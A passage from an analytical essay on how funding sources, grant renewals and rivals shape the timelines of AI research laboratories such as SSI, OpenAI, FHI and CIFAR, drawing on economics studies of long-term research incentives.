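*Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) reported the size of SSI's last funding round. SSI has about 50 employees, and its total funding of about $8 billion is nearly 60 times the cash that OpenAI ever raised in donations. According to a joint announcement by Nvidia (2026) and SSI, their new partnership will also give SSI ten times as much compute.

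SSI has resisted some pressure too. Meta reportedly tried to buy it in 2025. Gross left that June, and Sutskever wrote in SSI's *Updates* (2025) that the company was flattered by buyers' interest but wanted to see its work through.

By 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). FutureSearch estimates a 40 percent chance that SSI will release nothing before the end of 2028. SSI's case shows that investors will fund a laboratory for more than two years without public results. It doesn't show whether the research is going well, because outsiders couldn't tell a laboratory close to a breakthrough from one that is stuck.

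There are some signs that SSI is becoming less insulated from commercial pressure. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. The stronger sign is that one investor, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, publicly said a model would launch within days. SSI had set no such date and no model launched, but customers and journalists were now expecting one. Sutskever had also softened his own position. In a November 2025 interview, he said that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would probably release its work gradually.

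The longer investors wait, the more the company also has to be worth to satisfy them. Someone who bought shares at the $32 billion valuation and wants 15 percent a year needs SSI to be worth about $130 billion after ten years, or $524 billion after twenty, even if it never issues another share. Nvidia can wait more easily than most investors because, as Globes points out, SSI will probably spend much of Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips.

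SSI has the money that OpenAI lacked in 2017, but it does not have AT&T's steady income or range of products, so it has nothing else to sell if its main idea fails. Its investors may need to wait ten years, and two and a half years is too short to show whether they will. The harder test will come if SSI needs to raise another large round before it has anything to show.

### Must the laboratory build the system itself?

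All of this assumes that the laboratory has to build the most advanced AI systems itself. But OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, says OpenAI will try to build safe AGI directly and will also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". OpenAI also promises in the charter to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project with similar values gets close to AGI first.

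Critics of OpenAI's restructuring have emphasized this distinction. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that under OpenAI's founding articles, any wish to build AGI must come second to the charitable purpose of making AGI benefit humanity. It quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If that is right, then to show that it needed $10 billion, OpenAI would have to show both that AGI costs that much and that building it was the best way for OpenAI to help.

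The charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This argument has some merit, since a laboratory with a leading model can show that a safety method works on the systems people use, and rivals and governments are more likely to listen to it. Musk also wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, which required it to be roughly as strong.

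Other missions need much less money. LawZero's theory and its tests of open models, for example, did not require training a frontier model. The decisive experiment in such work may cost only thousands of dollars. The case for taking investors' money is therefore strong for a laboratory that aims to lead the field, but weak for one that aims to help whoever leads it. OpenAI had to choose between these aims before it could know how much money it needed, and its founders' emails are nearly all about leading.

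A laboratory that helps other laboratories has to rely on them for access to their models. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release in 2023, without training such a model itself. But OpenAI decided which versions the testers could use and did not give them the final one.

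## The case that donors, hosts and rivals set deadlines too

OpenAI owned no part of ARC, yet it decided which versions of GPT-4 ARC could test. People in the third camp think this kind of dependence matters more than whether a laboratory has owners. In their view, whoever can take away a laboratory's money, premises or staff sets its timetable, and a donor can do that to a charity about as easily as an investor can to a company.

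Scholars who study organisations call this resource dependence. Pfeffer and Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that outside suppliers explain much of what an organisation does. An organisation depends heavily on a supplier if it badly needs a resource, the supplier is free to give that resource to someone else, and few others provide it. The resource doesn't have to be expensive. Electricity is a small part of most laboratories' costs, but they would close without it.

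In this account, a supplier doesn't need to own anything to have influence. One of the book's case studies is about American defence contractors, which a government can influence just by being their main customer. The review *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) describes the theory as arguably the most comprehensive of its period. That breadth is also a weakness, because almost anything a laboratory needs can count as a resource. The theory is therefore better at showing who could pressure a laboratory than at predicting whether they will.

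### Six renewals in twenty years

Suppose a charity plans a 20-year research programme and pays for it with three-year grants. It needs seven grants, so it has to win six renewals. If each renewal has the same chance *p* of success and the decisions are independent, then

chance of finishing = p⁶

If each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success, the programme has a 26 percent chance of reaching its end. At 90 percent, that chance rises to 53 percent. To be 80 percent sure of finishing, the charity would need about a 96 percent chance at each renewal. Two-year grants would be worse, because they would require nine renewals, and at 80 percent each the chance of finishing is only 13 percent.

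A funder that has renewed a grant twice probably likes the work, so real renewal decisions aren't independent. Suppose half of all programmes have a 95 percent chance at every renewal and the other half have 65 percent. The average chance at the first renewal is still 80 percent, but about 41 percent of the programmes would finish, because the favoured ones usually win every renewal. So 0.26 is too low for a laboratory with a loyal funder.

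Renewals affect the research even if the funder approves every one. A team with a three-year grant that reapplies a year before the money runs out has two years to produce something the funder will like, so it has a reason to pick problems it can solve in that time. A donor could promise never to ask for results, but, like SSI's investors, it might then struggle to tell slow research from failed research.

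### The FTX Future Fund

A grant's reliability also depends on the donor's fortune. The FTX Future Fund, a charity, depended mainly on Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023).

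The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), the team said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, put the fund's pledges at $160 million, including a lot for AI safety research. Some researchers at leading universities never got the money they had been promised, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

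Money that had already arrived wasn't safe either. The managers of a bankrupt company can ask for recent gifts back so that they can repay its creditors, and FTX's managers collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. (That covers all kinds of charity, not just AI research.)

The collapse also affected groups that had never applied to FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in the same fields for about a month, because it suddenly had many more projects to consider and its own funds had shrunk with the stock market. It later helped some of the stranded organisations, and lists another $753,162 for individuals who had to change their career plans.

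Anthropic had a much easier time because it didn't have to repay anything. Bankman-Fried had led a $580 million investment round in the company, but FTX had bought shares, so its managers recovered the money by selling them to other investors in 2024. Legal form mattered a lot in this case and favoured the company with shareholders, which counts against the view that it matters little.

### One large funder

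AI safety groups now rely heavily on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what 13 funders give to AI safety:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
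| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | About $32 million | About $138 million |

On these figures, Coefficient's share is falling from about 72 percent to 54 percent. The estimates are rough, and they include some money twice when one funder gives through another. The second-largest funder in 2026 gets its wealth from its stake in OpenAI, so a group that takes its money to study the dangers of OpenAI's models faces a new kind of dependence.

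Coefficient Giving's views affect which research happens and how fast. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admits to blind spots and says it was slow to see that better AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile. It also notes that Good Ventures passes over some promising opportunities. A group that Coefficient turns down can try other funders, but none has nearly as much money.

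Coefficient is also in a hurry, because its staff think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, about as much as in the whole of 2025. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The safety laboratory Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. Coefficient believes most of its work is worth doing even if such AI takes longer to arrive, but a laboratory that wants 15 years to develop a theory has to seek money from a funder that is planning partly for the next three years.

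Still, the same funder has been patient before. It began supporting AI safety in 2015, when the field was tiny, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme that has grown from five fellows in its first official class to around 100 at a time. One rich donor can decide to wait without persuading anybody else, which is harder for a fund that answers to many contributors. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also warns his staff against treating the groups they fund "almost like subcontractors", which suggests he thinks they might.

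### Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute

A laboratory can have willing donors and still be unable to spend their money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 with enough money to employ a few people for three years. It lasted 19 years, and its researchers were among the first to study the dangers of advanced AI. They didn't have to teach, and Bostrom tried to protect them from the usual pressure to publish in journals.

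The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so it needed the faculty's cooperation to hire people and accept grants. In its closing statement, FHI says the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, blamed "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy" in the final report, according to the Oxford Times.

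Former staff told Ough, for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that they had once counted 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account, and had named a unit of administrative effort "the Oxford". A donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts of COVID-19, but the university's procedures made the grant so hard to accept that the work never happened. Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor, asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but staff said the request was poorly received.

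The university found FHI difficult to host. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the official email system, travelled without risk assessments, and left the faculty to pay for a visitor's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scholars programme, resigned in 2021 in a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

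Oxford has said very little in public about the closure. It said in a statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, had decided to close FHI after doing so, and recognised the institute's contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of capacity to manage FHI. Oxford had suspended him in 2023 while it investigated an offensive email about race that he wrote in 1996. The investigation ended in his favour, and by his account the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure.

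Most of these details come from FHI's side, since the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed. But the Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests, was still working in the same faculty when FHI closed, which suggests that FHI's conduct was part of the problem. The case also fits Pfeffer and Salancik's theory well. The faculty didn't need to be a major funder to have power over FHI, because it controlled whether FHI could use anyone else's money. FHI's staff discussed leaving Oxford but stayed because they valued the association.

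### Pressure from rivals

Rivals can hire away a non-profit's staff or finish its work first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled the pay of people they hired from EleutherAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). A venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, over 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman, its director, declined. Meanwhile, foundations kept asking her how they could know EleutherAI wouldn't "pull an OpenAI".

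EleutherAI no longer tries to build the largest open models, because groups with far more money are doing it. It studies how AI systems make decisions and maintains datasets that other researchers use. Ai2 has moved partly towards practical tools, including one that detects illegal fishing. Ted Schmitt, who works on conservation there, said companies would do some things anyway and Ai2 should look for work they leave undone.

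That may be a good use of donations. On Nelson's argument, a charity should be glad to drop work that a company will do. But a 20-year plan is then fragile, because it may last only until somebody richer becomes interested in the same problem.

### Ways to depend less on others

An endowment removes the need for renewals. A 20-year programme costs a little less to endow than a permanent one because it can spend the principal. If $100 million earns 5 percent a year after inflation, it can pay out $5 million a year indefinitely, or about $8 million a year for 20 years. Even so, few donors give enough. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Paul Allen endowed Ai2 with $125 million, but 5 percent of that would be only $6.25 million a year, and Ai2 still had to adjust when its main funder changed its policy.

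An endowed laboratory gives up outside scrutiny, because nobody can withdraw the money if it stops doing useful work. The donor also loses the chance to do more now. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. An endowment also can't slow the rest of the field. MIRI changed direction because AI was advancing, not because a donor had told it to.

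A public laboratory can work at a scale that few donors could afford. Sutskever has compared AI with particle physics, where governments pay for the biggest accelerators. CERN, the European physics laboratory, approved its Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's member states share the cost under a treaty, so no single government can easily shut it down.

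Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) argues that universities and public institutions can put openness first because they aren't built around shareholders' returns. It also acknowledges that universities lack the computing power, data and engineers to train people for work on large models. Public money also carries political risk. In the United States, nearly 95,000 scientists have left federal employment, according to Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos*. The National Institutes of Health published 120 calls for research proposals in 2025, down from as many as 850 a year. A public laboratory therefore depends on the outcome of elections instead of the support of donors, and it usually has to follow government rules on pay and hiring.

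**A fixed-term research organisation** does one job and then closes. In "Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups" (*Nature*, 2022), Adam Marblestone and colleagues argued for creating these, which they call focused research organizations (FROs). They are meant for work that is too big for a university group but not profitable enough for a company, such as building a tool for a whole field. A full-time team gets about five years of funding and agrees at the start what it will deliver. One of the first, E11 Bio, is developing cheaper ways to map the connections between brain cells. Lean FRO, which began a five-year plan in 2023, improves Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check.

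The team doesn't have to win a renewal halfway through or publish papers to keep everyone employed, but it has to know from the beginning what it is building. "Make proof-checking software faster" is a suitable task, but "find out how to control an AI that is smarter than us" is not, because nobody knows which steps would get there. A 20-year programme could use four of these organisations in a row. It would still need three renewals, and if each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of getting all three would be 51 percent. But every organisation would leave something useful behind even if the next never started.

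### Are several small donors easier to resist?

Defenders of non-profits can argue that donors exert less pressure than investors. A laboratory with ten small donors can refuse one donor's demands and lose only a tenth of its budget. A company can't so easily refuse an investor who has a third of the votes and a seat on the board. Many of the groups Coefficient funds want less than half of their money to come from any one source.

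Having several donors makes a laboratory safer if it can manage on less than its full budget. If a laboratory has five equal donors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of renewing, and can survive on three of them, it has a 94 percent chance of getting through each round, compared with 80 percent for a laboratory with one donor. If it also replaces any lost donors before the next round, its chance of getting through six rounds is about 70 percent, compared with 26 percent with one donor. But if it needs at least four of the five, its chance falls to 74 percent in each round and 16 percent over six. A laboratory that spends everything it raises is safer with one donor than with five who are each as likely to renew.

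The donors may not be independent either. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, according to Manifund. He also funds Lightcone Commons, a newer grant-making scheme. If a laboratory has grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, some of the money from each could be his.

Small funders also close or withdraw grants. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and closed in August 2026. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher three days after announcing it, because of things he had said in public.

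A small donor can also have more influence than its share of the budget suggests. If a laboratory gets half its money from Coefficient and refuses to take a larger share, losing a donor who gives 10 percent of the budget means giving up an equal amount from Coefficient, so the budget falls by 20 percent.

The argument for small donors is strongest when they are compared with investors who have votes. A company can ignore investors without votes until it needs to raise more money, because they can't ask it for their money back. A small donor, by contrast, can stop paying at the next renewal.

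## Whether longer deadlines produce better research

Twenty years of funding does not guarantee good research. Extra time lets researchers try ideas that will probably fail, but they may also use it to continue with ideas that already have. Economists have a fairly clear theory of when longer deadlines help, and some good evidence from biology. There is less evidence from AI, and most of it comes from individual cases.

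### When a new approach is worth trying

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) set out the theory with a model of one worker who succeeds or fails in each of two periods. The conventional method has a known chance of success, while the new method's chance is unknown and looks lower at first. If the new method works, the worker learns that it is probably better and keeps using it, and if it fails, the worker goes back to the conventional method.

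Suppose the conventional method works 50 percent of the time. The new method has a 40 percent chance of working at first, but a success would raise that estimate to 80 percent. Using the conventional method twice gives one success on average. Trying the new method first gives

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

The new method will probably fail the first time, but it is slightly better overall because the worker can use what they learn from that attempt in the second period.

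Manso notes that a worker with more periods ahead should sacrifice more at the start, since the knowledge stays useful for longer. With the same 50 and 80 percent, and *n* periods in total, the new method is worth trying if its first chance of success is at least

0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.3 × (*n* − 1))

| Periods in total | Lowest first chance worth trying |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 7% |

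I think this is the best argument for long deadlines. An idea with a one-in-thirteen chance of working is worth trying for a researcher with twenty periods ahead, but not for one with only two. But the calculation depends on one period being enough to show whether the idea works, and in research on advanced AI it often isn't.

### Why a funder should tolerate early failure

A funder who wants researchers to explore usually can't see which method they are using. It sees only their results, and a researcher who does no work at all will also produce failures. With the two-period numbers above, the possible results have these chances:

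| Result | Tries the new method first | Uses the conventional method twice |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 32% | 25% |
| Success, then failure | 8% | 25% |
| Failure, then success | 30% | 25% |
| Failure, then failure | 30% | 25% |

A bonus for early success would push researchers towards the conventional method, which at first succeeds 50 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the new method. A bonus for succeeding twice would push them towards the new method. Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing extra for an early success, pays well for two successes, and gives people who fail early a good reason to keep working. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails, as Manso explained in *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008).

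If the new method is very unlikely to work, an early failure can be better evidence that a researcher explored it than two successes, and the best contract may pay for early failure. But researchers who did no work would also collect that payment, so the funder must combine it with a large reward for later success.

The model implies that short grants are a poor way to fund exploratory research in laboratories. To encourage exploration, the funder must commit at the start to rewarding later results. A series of short contracts costs more, and in some cases can't get anybody to explore. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it can also push people towards safe work.

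Researchers also need prompt feedback to decide whether to abandon an approach. Manso's model therefore supports long commitments with regular feedback rather than leaving researchers alone for twenty years.

It may also be hard to persuade people that failure is acceptable. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new services and gave the team a target failure rate of 30 percent. In the first year, only 10 percent of the team's experiments failed. Its leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Researchers at an AI laboratory might choose safe projects for the same reason, even if their director had promised to tolerate failure.

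### The lemonade stand experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on 379 people in a computer laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district, and admitted that he had never tried anywhere else.

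The best location was the school, where customers wanted cheap, sweet, pink lemonade. A participant who moved there had to change at least two other things to match the old profits, so the first attempts usually earned less.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different pay schemes. The amounts are in francs, an experimental currency worth one US cent each.

| Group | Pay | Ended at the school |
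|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 50 francs a period | 60% |
| Pay for performance | Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Exploration | Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 80% |
| Termination | As for exploration, but the game ended at period 10 if profits so far were below 800 francs | 45% |
| Golden parachute | As for termination, plus 250 francs if the game ended early | 65% |

The last two figures leave out participants whose game ended early. Even so, the threat of an early end nearly halved the success rate of the exploration scheme. Participants could reach 800 francs by following the old manager's advice, so they had a safe way to keep their jobs. A grant renewal can have the same effect if researchers can win it by steadily publishing ordinary papers.

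The fixed-wage group most closely resembles a laboratory with a large endowment and no reviews. Its members could explore without losing any money, but they put in less effort than the exploration group. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 in the exploration group, and only 55 percent kept careful records, compared with 82 percent. Tolerance of failure helped most when people also had something to gain from succeeding later.

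Participants may have taken the exploration scheme as a hint that they ought to explore, so Ederer and Manso ran a version in which people saw two schemes and rolled a die to determine which one they got. Of those who rolled the exploration scheme, 69 percent still ended at the school. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States.

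A bigger limitation is that the experimenters had put a better location than the business district in the game. If the business district had been the best location, exploring would only have cost participants money. The game also lasted only about an hour and told participants their profits after every period. The experiment is good evidence that pay affects exploration, but it can't show how many unexplored ideas in AI are worth pursuing.

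### Howard Hughes investigators

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares working scientists funded by two American institutions. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, supports biologists for five years at a time and lets them choose and change their projects. It is lenient at the first review and reduces funding gradually for people it drops. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, mostly gives grants of three to five years for specified projects. Its reviewers expect a detailed plan and are less forgiving if the work fails.

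HHMI chooses scientists who are already very successful, so a comparison with average NIH grantees would be misleading. Azoulay and his colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They adjusted for the remaining differences in two steps:

1. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance that HHMI would appoint someone like that. They then gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled HHMI investigators.
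2. They compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, so that a scientist who had always published more would not distort the result.

The HHMI investigators published about 39 percent more papers than the comparison suggested they would have without the appointment, and about 96 percent more papers in the most cited 1 percent. They also moved into newer topics.

HHMI investigators also published about 35 percent more flops. Azoulay and his colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it was cited less, allowing for its age, than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment.

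The main objection is that HHMI may be good at spotting scientists who are about to do their best work. If so, those scientists would have published more highly cited papers anyway. The weighting could not correct for this selection, because HHMI's reviewers read unpublished plans and talk to colleagues, and none of that appears in a publication record.

Azoulay and his colleagues answered that rising stars should have fewer flops, so the increase suggests that HHMI investigators took more risks. I find this only partly convincing, because the share of flops hardly changes if someone publishes 39 percent more papers and 35 percent more flops. The HHMI group was unusual because its share of papers in the top 1 percent rose by about 41 percent. That is consistent with greater risk-taking, but also with good selection.

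Prestige probably explains less of the result. In "Matthew: Effect or Fable?" (2014), Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested whether other scientists cite HHMI investigators more because of their appointment, using papers the investigators had published beforehand. Citations to those papers rose only slightly and briefly. Money is harder to rule out, since HHMI gives its investigators generous funding as well as long deadlines.

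The study is still the best evidence for giving researchers more freedom. In an interview with MIT News, Azoulay said a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". But HHMI reviewed its researchers every five years, not much less often than the NIH did. The study supports more forgiving reviews and greater freedom between them, but it doesn't test what happens when nobody reviews the work for twenty years.

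### Racing to publish first

Rivals can make researchers hurry even if their funder is patient. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this effect in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field is unusually good for this because researchers deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could use these scores to measure how carefully a team had worked, without relying on citation counts.

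They estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone had solved its structure, using facts such as how many papers already discussed the protein. They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking with proteins near the bottom. Those near the top were 60 percent more likely to attract a race between teams. Scientists solved their structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a large drop.

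Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower for important proteins only because they were harder to solve. They looked at government-funded structural genomics groups, whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins and make later discoveries easier. These groups published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures fell less as the proteins became more important, which suggests that competition caused part of the drop among other scientists. Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers in several fields, who expected to work faster and do fewer checks if they thought they had competitors.

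The rush is understandable. In a separate paper, *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals.

Later teams usually repaired the poor structures, but they generally had to run a whole new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimated the total cost since 1971 at $2.3–6.6 billion, or $1.5–8.8 billion if they allowed for more uncertainty about the price of an experiment. The offsetting benefit was that other scientists got the first version two months sooner.

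Many of these scientists worked at universities, so having no shareholders didn't protect them from haste. The structural genomics groups did better because they had a different job. An AI laboratory could copy them by promoting people for careful datasets, failed replications and tools, even if somebody else publishes the exciting result first. However, the delay at stake in biology was only a few months, and a laboratory can give people time to check their work without giving them decades.

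### Neural networks in Canada

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by governments, is the usual example of patient funding in AI. It supported research on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, when most computer scientists considered them a dead end. Almost all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

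CIFAR was supporting the field by 1987, when it offered Geoffrey Hinton a fellowship. He told CIFAR that the offer was part of the reason he moved to Canada. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed what became its best-known programme, on how brains learn and how machines might learn in similar ways. According to Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Hinton led it for ten years. CIFAR gave it about $10 million over that period.

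The programme cost very little, partly because universities paid most members' salaries. CIFAR's money helped a scattered group of researchers meet, share ideas and train students. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants, and later schools have more than 2,700 alumni.

The clearest success came in 2012, eight years after the programme started. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the next best team. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, another member of the programme, shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

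CIFAR has an interest in taking credit for this, but outsiders also give it some. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams* describes CIFAR as funding neural networks when they were "anything but fashionable". The 2012 result also depended on fast graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, and on a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that other researchers had assembled. CIFAR's long-term funding kept a community together until both existed. It's hard to know whether the same people would have succeeded without it, but a delay of a few years seems more likely to me than complete failure.

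The programme was also less insulated than the story suggests. CIFAR decides every five years whether to renew each of its programmes. Between reviews, the researchers could test their networks on handwriting, speech and photographs, and compare their scores with other researchers' results. One widely used set of test images, CIFAR-10, is named after the institute.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American computer companies had set up in Texas. He thought AI programs made foolish mistakes because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that a person can't be in two places at once. So he had staff write this knowledge down by hand, as rules in a formal logical language.

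Lenat estimated early on that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. He expected that in about the mid-1990s it would know enough to start learning most of the rest by reading. But Cyc never became able to replace the people writing its rules. The project moved to a private company, Cycorp, which earned its money from government contracts and sales, and Lenat led it until he died in 2023.

Yuxi Liu estimated in "Obituary for Cyc" (2025) that Cyc had used about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. It had accumulated around 30 million rules, more than 100 times Lenat's early figure, without achieving general common sense. It had some practical uses. For example, the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to help researchers search patient records, and Cycorp built a program to teach children mathematics.

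Outsiders found Cyc hard to assess because its developers published relatively little and kept most of the system private. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions and found that Cyc couldn't handle many of them.

Project Halo, a more formal test funded by Paul Allen's company Vulcan, followed about ten years later. Cycorp and two other teams each encoded 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus, and their systems then answered previously unseen questions. All three did about as well as a typical student, and the common-sense knowledge Cyc had accumulated over twenty years gave it no clear advantage.

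Cyc still had defenders. In "Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that adding Cyc's explicit, checkable reasoning to language models could make them more reliable. That may be right, but it would be a much smaller achievement than Lenat set out to produce. Meanwhile, language models have learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing the rules.

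Cyc shows that a project can continue for decades after missing its most important milestone if its leader believes in it and somebody keeps funding it. Cycorp was a company, however, so Cyc isn't evidence that non-profits waste money.

### How to stop the right projects

A strict reviewer in 1994 might have stopped research on both Cyc and neural networks, and one who trusted enthusiastic experts might have let both continue. A long deadline by itself protects bad ideas as much as good ones, so a laboratory that sets one also needs some way to tell them apart.

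The difference between the two projects was much easier to see by about 2010. Neural networks were improving on tests that their inventors had not designed, and they generally improved further with more data and faster chips. Cyc's most visible measure of progress was the number of rules it contained, which mainly measured how much work its staff had done. In a useful review, outsiders would check what the system can do now that it couldn't do at the last review.

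Reviews don't have to be very accurate to be worthwhile. Suppose a funder supports many 20-year projects, each costing $1 million a year, and one in ten will eventually succeed. Without reviews, each success costs $200 million. Now suppose the funder reviews every project after five years and stops 80 percent of the bad ones. The result depends on how many good ones survive:

| Good projects that survive the review | Cost of each success |
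|---|---|
| 100% | $92 million |
| 80% | $111 million |
| 60% | $143 million |
| 40% | $208 million |

The review lowers the cost per success as long as it keeps at least 42 percent of the good projects. Cyc would be a good candidate for stopping under this policy, which would leave money to support several other ideas.

The calculation assumes that good ideas are replaceable. If only one group is pursuing an approach, as was nearly true of some neural network research, stopping its work by mistake could set the field back by years. A funder can reduce that danger by cutting an unfashionable project to a few people instead of closing it. CIFAR's programme cost about $1 million a year, so CIFAR would have lost relatively little money if it had failed. Cyc cost roughly $5 million a year, by Liu's estimate, for four times as long as CIFAR's programme.

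This option is less useful if the next step needs an expensive experiment, such as training a frontier model.

### What evidence from AI laboratories would help

None of the studies compares AI laboratories that are alike except for their deadlines. SSI and LawZero, for example, differ in their owners, budgets, staff and research questions, so even a major success at one wouldn't reveal much about the effect of deadlines.

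The most convincing test would be a lottery. A large funder could choose a group of good AI researchers and randomly give half of them ten years of support, while the rest got the same amount each year through renewable two-year grants. Both groups would need similar access to compute. After ten years, judges who didn't know who had which grant would assess the results. They would have to count abandoned projects too, or a few famous successes might make the long grants look better than they were.

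If 10 percent of researchers on short grants produced something important and 20 percent of those on long grants did, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There aren't enough AI laboratories for that, so the funder would have to randomise individual researchers or small teams. It might also need to add a third group with ten-year support and a review every two years that gave advice but couldn't end the funding. This would directly test what Manso's model predicts, which is that feedback without the threat of dismissal would often work best for exploration.

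Laboratories could provide weaker evidence much sooner. They could deposit dated research plans with an independent archive and record every two years which projects they had stopped, who made the decision, and whether the reason was a bad result, a lack of money or a rival's progress. A company as secretive as SSI could keep its plans sealed for ten years. If laboratories with longer funding mostly dropped projects because of bad results, and those with shorter funding mostly did so because of money or rivals, that would be good evidence that the deadlines were affecting the research. It would not show which laboratories had made better discoveries.

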